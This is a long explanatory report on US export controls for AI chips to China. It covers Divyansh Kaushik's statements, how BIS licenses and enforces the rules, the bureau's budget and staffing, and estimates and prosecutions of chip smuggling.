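# Divyansh Kaushik on enforcing AI chip export controls and stopping chip smuggling

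## Who is Divyansh Kaushik, and how do US controls on AI chips work?

Divyansh Kaushik is a Washington adviser on technology and national security who trained as a machine-learning researcher. He argues for strict US controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and thinks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot enforce them with its present staff, budget and tools. BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls and licenses exports. Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence. AI chips are high-performance processors, usually Nvidia's, that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022 and has rewritten the restrictions several times.

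### Kaushik's career and employer

According to Carnegie Mellon University, Kaushik earned a master's degree there in 2019 and a doctorate in 2022. His present employer, Beacon Global Strategies, says his doctoral work was on models that keep performing well in environments not covered in their training. He then moved into policy, joining the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that brings scientific advice to government, as a fellow in 2022. He became its associate director for emerging technologies and national security in 2023. The publications the federation lists from those years are mostly about visas for foreign researchers, research funding and AI legislation, and none mentions export controls in its title.

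Beacon announced on 6 June 2024 that Kaushik was joining as a vice president. The Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation, which gave him a scholarship for his master's, says his job is to advise technology companies and startups on national security questions around AI and semiconductors.

He testified to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee on 12 September 2024. The committee's official record, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), lists him with two other witnesses, Helena Fu of the Energy Department and Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A year earlier, he sent the same committee a written statement on behalf of the Federation, *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role* (2023).

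*Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, from 2024, focused on the national laboratories, Chinese espionage against them, and the foreign scientists they depend on, rather than on chip smuggling. Kaushik wanted the government to find the rare bad actor and continue to welcome everyone else. He came close to his position on chips when he told the senators that Congress had already passed the necessary research security laws and that "the focus now should be on effective implementation".

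He testified that day as a senior fellow at American Policy Ventures. The biography at the end of his testimony doesn't mention Beacon, which he had joined three months earlier. Beacon lists the fellowship as non-resident, so he seems to have held both posts at once.

Beacon has a commercial interest in this subject. Beacon Global Strategies' *Practice Areas* lists a technology policy practice for "tech sector clients" and an export control practice for clients in semiconductors, critical minerals and energy storage. The firm announced an expanded export control offering in October 2024 (Beacon Global Strategies, 2024) and made it a separate practice on 13 January 2026 (Beacon Global Strategies, 2026), two days before BIS eased its rules on a major Nvidia chip. Meghan Harris, a former adviser to the head of BIS, leads the practice. Kevin Kurland joined as senior adviser after nearly three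 decades at the bureau, where he was principal deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement from 2020 to 2025. The firm also hired Gabriella Carney, who had worked on chip and AI controls during eleven years at BIS. The January announcement does not mention Kaushik.

This background matters because Kaushik's firm sells advice about the rules he comments on, though it is unclear which way that would push him. Strict controls reduce a chipmaker's sales in China, but a company that already obeys the rules may benefit when smugglers are shut out, and almost any change in the rules brings an advisory firm work. His views may also reflect what he learned from colleagues who ran enforcement at BIS. His employer's client list is not evidence about whether the bureau has enough inspectors.

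### One chip sale, from classification to penalty

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the act also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, whether by Americans or foreigners. It applies to foreign-made goods if they contain more than a minimal amount of US content. So BIS can have jurisdiction over a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Malaysian company resells.

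A Chinese cloud company might, for example, buy a batch of H200s. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip when President Trump announced in December 2025 that China could buy it.

The exporter first classifies the goods using the Commerce Control List, in which BIS assigns a number to each kind of item. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that high-performance AI chips fall under 3A090 and 4A090. The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is around 15,800.

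The classification and destination then determine whether the exporter needs a licence. An H200 going to China requires one. The buyer's identity also matters, because BIS maintains an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence and has further rules for military users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies then review the application. Until January 2026, they reviewed H200 applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning that the default was to refuse. The Congressional Research Service reports that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" exports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review, without that presumption, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

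To avoid a presumption of denial, the exporter must provide several certifications or commit to providing them before export. It must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. For each chip, the total TPP it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. It must also confirm that no military user will get the chips or access them over a network, describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and name any remote users from China, Russia or five other countries.

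Before shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States picks a sample of the chips and tests it. The laboratory cannot have any stake in the deal beyond its fee. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for the test, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they do. Congress has banned any fee in connection with an export licence application, and the Congressional Research Service says it is debatable whether the tariff complies with that ban.

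The laboratory can only confirm what the chips are. Information about where they will go and who will use them comes from paperwork, much of which originates with the buyer. In the rule, BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of that paperwork, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

One such method is the end-use check, in which officials visit or make inquiries to confirm that exported goods are located and used as the buyer declared. These checks are the weak point in controlling sales to China. BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

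BIS can impose civil penalties on violators, and the Justice Department can prosecute them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced in February 2026 that Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, would pay $252 million for illegal exports. In July 2025 the software company Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million for selling chip design tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. That punishment came four years after the last sale. Both companies are also easy to find and able to pay, unlike a shell company set up to buy one shipment of servers. An exporter's liability depends partly on what it knew about the end use, so a seller who was deceived may owe nothing.

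### Smuggling, diversion and transshipment

Smuggling means knowingly moving controlled chips to a destination or user the law forbids. Diversion means redirecting goods from the declared buyer or destination to another, often after a lawful first sale. Transshipment means routing goods through a third country on the way to their destination, and by itself it is an ordinary part of trade.

Suppose a company sells servers to a data centre in Malaysia, and the data centre's owner later resells them to a firm in Shenzhen without a licence. The owner has diverted the chips, and has also smuggled them if he knew the resale was illegal. The original seller may have done nothing wrong. If the data centre was a front from the start and the servers only passed through Malaysia, they were also transshipped.

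CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine several tactics and the risks compound. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Nvidia chips were still reaching China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities. According to the Lokmat Times, BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on."

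### The chip rules from 2022 to January 2026

Before 2022, the United States controlled chips mostly by restricting sales to named companies. The first Trump administration put Huawei and other Chinese firms on the Entity List. But a listed company can sell a business, which may then fall outside the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers.

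In October 2022, BIS began to control exports of AI chips to all of China based on the chips' performance. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, which enforcers now had to keep out of the country whoever the buyer was. Nvidia could still legally sell very similar chips there. It cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified versions as the A800 and H800. Enforcement could not have stopped these sales because they broke no rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

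BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It switched to limits on total processing performance and performance density (roughly, total processing performance divided by the chip's area), so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the link between chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries that chips might pass through, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. This gave enforcers authority over shipments that had previously needed no licence, and many more shipments to check. Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 that stayed under the new limits but kept fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models.

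The Biden administration went much further in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and others faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries would get chips under licence, with a cap on the total computing power each company could send to each country. Smuggling was part of the reason for the rule. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, says growing evidence of smuggling pushed BIS to widen its controls repeatedly. The cap would have limited how much could leak through any one country, but BIS would have had to track the totals. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, which spared BIS a huge accounting task but also took away a tool against middlemen.

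Meanwhile, sales of the H20 to China had become subject to negotiation. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, which amounted to a ban. In July it reversed course, and the chipmakers agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales (World Economic Forum, 2025). Enforcement officers now had to check the date and paperwork of an H20 shipment to tell whether it was legal.

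BIS also reportedly held back other measures against China during that year's tariff talks, according to the Congressional Research Service. More inspectors would not have changed that. By then, the bureau was writing fewer and simpler rules and had lost many of its senior career officials, according to the lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*.

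The H200 rule took effect on 15 January 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2026) announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. The rule eases controls only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Applications to re-export the chip to China from a third country, or to supply it to a Chinese company's data centre abroad, still face a presumption of denial.

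This makes smuggling harder to identify. Under the old policy, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence that somebody had broken the law. Now the chip may have arrived under a licence, so an investigator has to match it to a specific shipment to find out whether it was exported legally.

BIS will also have more licences to police. It expected about 100 extra applications a year, and estimated that applicants would spend 28.3 hours in total on the added paperwork, or 17 minutes per application. The rule does not estimate how long BIS staff will need to review the applications or check on the chips after delivery, but the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, expects that more licensed trade will take more resources to monitor.

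## What does Kaushik say is wrong with enforcement, and is BIS too weak for the job?

Kaushik has said little in public about how BIS catches smugglers. His clearest criticism is of the White House. He argues that when the United States trades away chip controls in negotiations, it loses the credibility it needs to get allies to adopt their own. Others have argued in detail that BIS lacks money, staff and tools. Much of their argument is sound, although the bureau's budget has grown more than some of them suggest.

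### Kaushik's statements on export controls

We found no op-ed by Kaushik on export enforcement, though one may well exist, since he often writes for National Defense Magazine, The Dispatch, the Daily Caller and Forbes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Divyansh Kaushik*. The articles that are easy to find cover other subjects. His work at a Washington think tank is on high-skilled immigration and metascience (the study of how science works), according to the Institute for Progress' *Divyansh Kaushik*. The one article listed on American Affairs' *Divyansh Kaushik* is also about immigration. It includes a passing remark that even strict export controls are not enough without leading-edge production.

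Kaushik's Senate appearance in September 2024 also reveals little about his view of BIS or its enforcement of chip controls. He wrote that policies must be "aggressively enforced", but he meant the measures that screen out foreign researchers with ties to the Chinese military. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-404*, Senator Josh Hawley asked him about American AI companies doing business in China. Kaushik replied that Washington had once encouraged such business, but that things had changed and a company investing there now was "inherently supporting an authoritarian regime". His answer was about investment, and he didn't mention BIS.

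Kaushik came closer to the subject in an interview on 3 June 2025, summarised in TBPN Digest's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025). The Trump administration was then arranging large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. His model for such sales was Microsoft's April 2024 deal with G42, an Emirati AI company. That deal came with an agreement between the US and Emirati governments that required G42 to phase out Chinese hardware within a set period and to restrict military and intelligence access. The new Gulf deals were not yet that specific, and it was unclear whether their security conditions would bind companies or governments.

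This matters for enforcement because Washington has more ways to press a government that breaks a promise than a reseller that disappears. The summary contains no complaint about BIS's resources. It describes China's export control system as immature compared with BIS's, and Kaushik was cautiously positive about the direction of American policy.

### The Hudson Institute remarks

About six weeks later the administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, in exchange for China easing its restrictions on some rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* reports that Kaushik criticised the decision that week at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington.

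For years the United States has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to "match" its controls on national security grounds and stop selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese companies lose sales if their governments agree. Kaushik thought this request might no longer work because "tomorrow we may decide to sell to China" for a better trade deal. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why a Dutch company should give up revenue for a principle that Washington is willing to abandon for a trade deal.

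CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* gives this argument some historical support. It says governments traditionally changed export controls when an adversary's behaviour changed, when technology reduced the risk or when a new threat appeared, and did not use them as bargaining chips. But it dates the break with this tradition to the Biden administration's unilateral controls of October 2022, so allies may have had doubts well before the H20 deal.

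Kaushik was right to call his point a "worry" and not something stronger. In November 2025, witnesses at a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing named insufficient allied controls as one reason China was getting chipmaking equipment, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). Kaushik would have predicted this, but one would expect it even without the H20 deal, because Dutch and Japanese companies had plenty of commercial reasons to resist controls.

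The administration argued that it had given up little. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H20 wasn't state of the art and that China might already have equivalent chips. Kaushik answered that "you don't even need a million" H20s and that 2,700 were enough to "gain supercomputer performance."

Kaushik's figure of 2,700 H20 chips is about right only if reduced-precision arithmetic counts as 32-bit. The US export regulations define a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The H20's commonly quoted speed is 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, a format Nvidia designed for AI that handles 32-bit numbers at reduced precision. Multiplying that by 2,700 gives 199.8 petaflops,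 just under the 32-bit threshold, so this is probably how Kaushik got his number.

In full 32-bit arithmetic, however, the H20's quoted speed is only 44 trillion operations per second, so 2,700 chips reach about 119 petaflops and a buyer would need about 4,550 to reach the threshold. In 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for physical simulations, the H20's speed is about 1 trillion operations per second, so the buyer would need 100,000 chips.

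The reduced-precision figure is more relevant to AI work, and even 4,550 chips is a small order compared with a million. But "supercomputer" is a legal category here, and owning one is little evidence that a buyer can build a leading AI model. At 16-bit precision, 2,700 H20s have about the combined speed of 400 H200s, and leading developers train on clusters many times that size.

The larger worry is that China could pool large numbers of weaker chips. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in a year, this would at least triple the AI computing power China could add domestically and might let Chinese developers close the gap with American ones. Kaushik also thought the H20 mattered for more than training. He wanted to deny China "the technology to diffuse" its best models as well as the models themselves, and the H20 is well suited to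 serving large numbers of users.

### Does BIS have enough money?

The evidence that BIS is too weak to enforce its existing rules comes from auditors, think tanks, former officials and the bureau's own leaders, not from these remarks.

CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* puts BIS's budget at just under $200 million and its staff at fewer than 600. Those employees cover every American dual-use export that might end up in Russia, Iran, North Korea or another restricted destination, and semiconductors are only one of hundreds of categories.

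The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS's funding grew by $97 million between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, roughly doubling. Consumer prices rose by about a third in those years, so if GAO's figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real increase was closer to 50%. These figures are hard to reconcile with how people who want a bigger budget often describe the present one, which is as stagnant. Erich Grunewald and Samuel Hammond say in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* that the core budget has been flat, and ECM's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot* (2025) includes a claim that the bureau went nearly a decade without an increase.

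It is less clear whether funding for enforcement alone has grown. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) says the enforcement budget has fallen in real terms. About 60% of the increase GAO found came in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and BIS used part of that money to better implement and enforce controls. Both could be true if CNAS started counting after that jump, or if most of the earlier growth went to other parts of the bureau. Either way, it is harder to show that enforcement funding has declined over a long period than that the budget failed to keep up with new duties.

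A 2026 CyberScoop op-ed, which is not by Kaushik, says BIS spent $122 million on enforcement in 2025, about three-fifths of its budget of just under $200 million. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. *More Guards, No Guides*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes that as a 91.5% increase, which implies that the current budget has risen to about $235 million.

### Does it have enough people?

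GAO counted 403 funded positions at BIS in 2013 and 585 in 2024, an increase of 45%. Over roughly the same period, according to Grunewald and Hammond, annual licence applications doubled to 40,000. The rules also became harder to apply, since in 2013 no one at BIS had to calculate a chip's performance density or work out whether a Malaysian data centre was a front. Matthew Borman, then a senior BIS official, told the New York Times that his staff spent "100 percent of our time on Russia sanctions, another 100 percent on China" and a third 100 percent on everything else.

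Timura and Toussaint described BIS in January 2026 as a 500-person agency. That is a round number, but it suggests that many funded positions were empty. Reports in 2026 put turnover among the staff who write rules and process licences at nearly 20%. Those employees don't chase smugglers, but investigators depend on them to say what a rule covers and whether a particular shipment needed a licence.

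BIS also posts export control officers abroad to carry out end-use checks. Funding for its officer in Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, has been precarious. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the bureau paid for full-time officers in Taiwan and Finland with temporary money that Congress provided in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine. BIS then had to ask for regular funding in fiscal 2025 to keep them.

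The number of additional staff BIS needs is unclear, partly because the bureau has not worked it out. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department start long-term workforce planning, and the department agreed.

### Does it have the right tools?

Reports have made similar complaints about BIS's software for years. In 2022, CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* described databases that crashed and analysts who relied on Google and Excel. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security* later described the same working methods, and a Senate subcommittee found in December 2024 that BIS had not meaningfully updated its technology in nearly two decades.

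Poor software matters because finding a front company mostly means comparing records. An investigator might notice that a new reseller shares an address with a company on the Entity List, or that it has ordered far more servers than its building could power. A person with a spreadsheet can do this for one suspicious buyer at a time. The foundation wants BIS to buy commercial data and use machine learning to check licence requests and flag odd patterns across all buyers. Someone would still have to follow up on the flags, and for Chinese buyers that means reading company registrations and procurement notices in Chinese.

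### What the shortage does to investigations

Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases than they could handle, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. His testimony is close to the best evidence that BIS lacks capacity, which would be cases it could have brought and didn't. Gregory Dunlap, who used to run the bureau's Los Angeles field office, made a similar point in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), saying that more funding would let agents finish investigations faster and look into more exporters.

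Kessler was asking for money and so had a reason to say that BIS was short of it. The same applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), which promises that with the requested funds BIS "will finally have the resources necessary". But admitting that it has cases it can't pursue is embarrassing for a bureau, which makes the admission more believable. Dunlap had already left and so had less reason to exaggerate the shortage.

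David Peters, the enforcement chief, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee's South and Central Asia subcommittee in February 2026. He said the risks to American technology had "never been higher" and called a proposed 123% funding increase "historic", according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. He also said stopping diversion was his office's priority. If so, BIS can't gain much by moving agents off less important work.

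One awkward fact about that hearing is its date. A month earlier, BIS had made it easier to sell the H200 to China.

### Political will and clear rules

Some critics think the main problem is political, and that BIS could do much more with its current staff if successive administrations wanted strict controls and stuck to them.

The December 2024 Senate inquiry supports both explanations. The subcommittee blamed Congress for underfunding BIS, but also criticised the bureau for failures that a lack of money doesn't excuse. BIS let semiconductor companies decide how to comply, without telling them what an export control programme had to contain or requiring any meaningful outside review. Writing a compliance standard takes a few capable lawyers and a willingness to upset the industry. When BIS found violations, its charges and fines were too weak to change companies' behaviour. It has since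 imposed at least one very large fine, the $252 million penalty on Applied Materials.

Licensing decisions also suggest that BIS's problem is not only a lack of staff. The National Interest's *The U.S. Must Use Its Export Controls* cites a House committee's finding that in 2022 BIS approved licences worth more than $23 billion for blacklisted Chinese entities and denied only 8% of the applications. Exporters tend not to apply when they expect a refusal, so the 8% makes the bureau look more lenient than it was. But an agency that was merely short of staff would be more likely to leave applications undecided than to approve them.

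More recent criticism concerns rules that are weak or keep changing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) says that after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on preventing diversion that was less effective because it wasn't binding. Agents can't charge a company for ignoring nonbinding guidance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) goes further, asking what the controls are now meant to achieve and how to measure their success. Without answers, it is hard to say how many enforcement staff would be enough.

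The two explanations are connected, because political decisions affect how much the bureau can do. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under Biden, told ECM in 2025 that there was "tension" between officials who wanted aggressive enforcement and the administration's focus on cutting costs. Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, blames much of the bureau's dysfunction on its leaders' "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff" in her office's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). She is a political opponent of those leaders, but the departures that Timura and Toussaint describe make her explanation plausible. If she is right, new money would pay for recruits but would not bring back the people who knew how the rules worked.

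A rule from 16 November 2026 aims to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through remote access, which means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network. More inspectors could not have closed this gap, because the problem was in the rules. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration acted in the same week that Trump was due to visit China, and while its own officials disagreed about chip sales, so trade diplomacy does not always prevent tighter controls.

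The announcement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is strange, because writing such rules is the bureau's job. The wording may mean that the White House no longer trusted the bureau to do it, or that the Commerce Department wanted to make clear whose idea the rule was.

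Kaushik already concedes much of the case about political will in his argument about credibility. The H20 reversal was a decision made at the top of the government, and BIS would have had to go along with it even with twice as many agents. The same is true of the H200. Kessler confirmed on 14 July 2026 that Chinese firms had bought some H200s, though he said there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

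Kaushik was talking about allies that make chipmaking equipment, but his argument also applies to smuggling. BIS needs foreign governments to admit its officers and stop suspicious shipments, and they have less reason to help if the chip is one that Washington may allow to be sold next month.

Capacity still matters, because chips more powerful than the H200 rule allows face a presumption of denial for export to China. The government has already decided to restrict those chips, so when smugglers move them, someone has to find the shipment.

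## How many AI chips reach China, and by what routes?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China. The estimates are rough and rest mostly on allegations that no court has tested.

Chinese companies also obtained computing power in two ways that people often count as smuggling. Their overseas subsidiaries bought chips during a year when it was unclear whether BIS still required a licence. They also rented chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until November 2026. Better policing could have stopped much of the smuggling, but it could do little about the subsidiaries' purchases until BIS said which rule it was enforcing, and almost nothing about rentals until the government wrote a new rule.

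### Estimates of smuggling

In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers ran a simulation many times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from plausible ranges each time. They modelled two kinds of smuggler. One kind uses shell companies to buy small lots from resellers in third countries. The other sets up a working cloud company as a front, orders large numbers of servers from the manufacturers and sends part of each order to China.

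The researchers took their inputs from press reports where they could. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have reason to exaggerate.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips had been smuggled into China in the roughly three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips in *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt so far at a total. Epoch thinks more than half were B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

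Epoch's own estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch got there by two methods and blended the results:

- **Chips leaving the legal supply chain.** Epoch listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for claims that might be false and chips that might not have arrived. It then scaled the total up on the assumption that journalists and investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion. The median was 530,000.
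- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely volume each one sold, and added something for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median was 700,000.

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the computing power on the list of allegations, and the Megaspeed entry is inferred from chips that Nvidia's inspectors did not count. The detection rate is also largely a guess, which Epoch based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch's range for that rate is 10% to 80%, which alone could change the estimate eightfold.

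Epoch's figure for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, close to CNAS's 140,000. But Epoch borrowed much of its dealer model from the CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent studies would be.

### Why the counts differ so much

C4ADS reported far smaller numbers in September 2026. In Chinese government records covering about six months, it found universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. If the shipped chips cost about as much each as the 56 in the government records, there were roughly 440 of them.

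| Source | Period | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | Chips named in purchase records | 56 chips |
| C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | Shipments found in trade data | $13.4 million |
| Financial Times | April to July 2025 | Reported black-market sales | Over $1 billion, or about 24,000 chips |
| CNAS | 2024 | Modelled total | About 140,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Modelled total | About 466,000 chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents |

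Different units explain a little of the gap between the Epoch and CNAS estimates. Epoch counts a B200 as about two and a half H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one, so its total is about 40% higher in H100-equivalents than in chips. Epoch's estimate also covers a longer period than CNAS's.

The estimates range from hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands mainly because the groups had different standards for what to count. C4ADS included a chip only if a document named it, and smugglers avoid creating such documents. CNAS heard of dealers who labelled their shipments as tea or toys, for example. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Its figures are good evidence that particular routes exist, but they don't reliably measure how many chips move along them.

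None of these figures includes chips that stayed outside China while Chinese companies used them. They also stop at or soon after the end of 2025, so they cannot show whether the recent prosecutions have reduced the trade.

### The criminal cases

The strongest evidence of completed smuggling comes from Texas. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty. Based on the plea deal, Epoch counts 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. At $25,000 each, about the price implied by other entries on Epoch's list, they would be worth around $44 million, so the $160 million should not be read as the value of the chips that arrived.

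In a smaller Florida case, prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa and used it to send 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Fortune (2026). The Justice Department says officers disrupted two further attempts, involving ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s, both more powerful chips than the A100.

The largest case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and others with diverting servers to China through a pass-through company, which received $2.5 billion worth. Epoch notes that the indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025, though prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the defendants had the pass-through company order ended up there.

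Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor in the case, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea makes it very hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not prove Liaw's part in it or the full $2.5 billion.

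The indictment also suggests that earlier arrests did not deter Liaw. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2025 a broker allegedly sent him a link to a Justice Department press release about arrests for chip smuggling. Liaw is said to have replied with a string of sobbing emojis and carried on.

Better policing could help with cases like this. Prosecutors say the pass-through company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, something a visit to its premises might reveal. BIS became suspicious and put a hold on shipments to the company, but Epoch notes a long gap between that hold and the indictment.

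EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the other prosecutions, involving apparently legitimate companies, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. American agents have to catch the chips before they reach China, because reselling them there breaks no Chinese law.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought huge amounts of Nvidia hardware, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling, Chinese ownership and rental apart.

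Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch treats the missing 50,000 as possible diversion, but allows that none of them may have gone to China. Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses, and by mid-December 2025 it claimed to have identified "substantially" all the products, according to Crypto News Navigator. An Nvidia official would not say whether the warehouse stock matched the missing number.

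Megaspeed's ownership also matters because, since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) draws on New York Times reporting to describe how Megaspeed changed hands at about that time. Three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its rules, a holding company owned by the businesswoman Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly created Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers then, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, later became its anchor customer.

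Suppliers shipped Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because it was formally a Singaporean company. If it was a front for a Chinese parent company, those sales needed licences even if every chip is still in Malaysia. C4ADS traced owners who may have ties to China, but this is far from proof that Megaspeed was a front. Megaspeed said in 2025 that it complied fully with American export rules.

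Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of renting chips to Chinese companies, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). If Megaspeed's ownership was what it claimed, much of that business may have been legal at the time. The Information alleged in November 2026 that a larger amount, $7.5 billion in chip shipments, had gone to Chinese companies, according to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang's Relationship Linked To $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Shipments To China* (2026). The possibility of legal rentals is a reason for caution with that figure, since shipments meant for Chinese companies do not necessarily go to China.

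### Nvidia's account of smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. But prosecutors now allege that half a billion dollars' worth of Supermicro servers went to China in April and May 2025. MarketWatch (2026) revisited Huang's remark after the Supermicro indictment.

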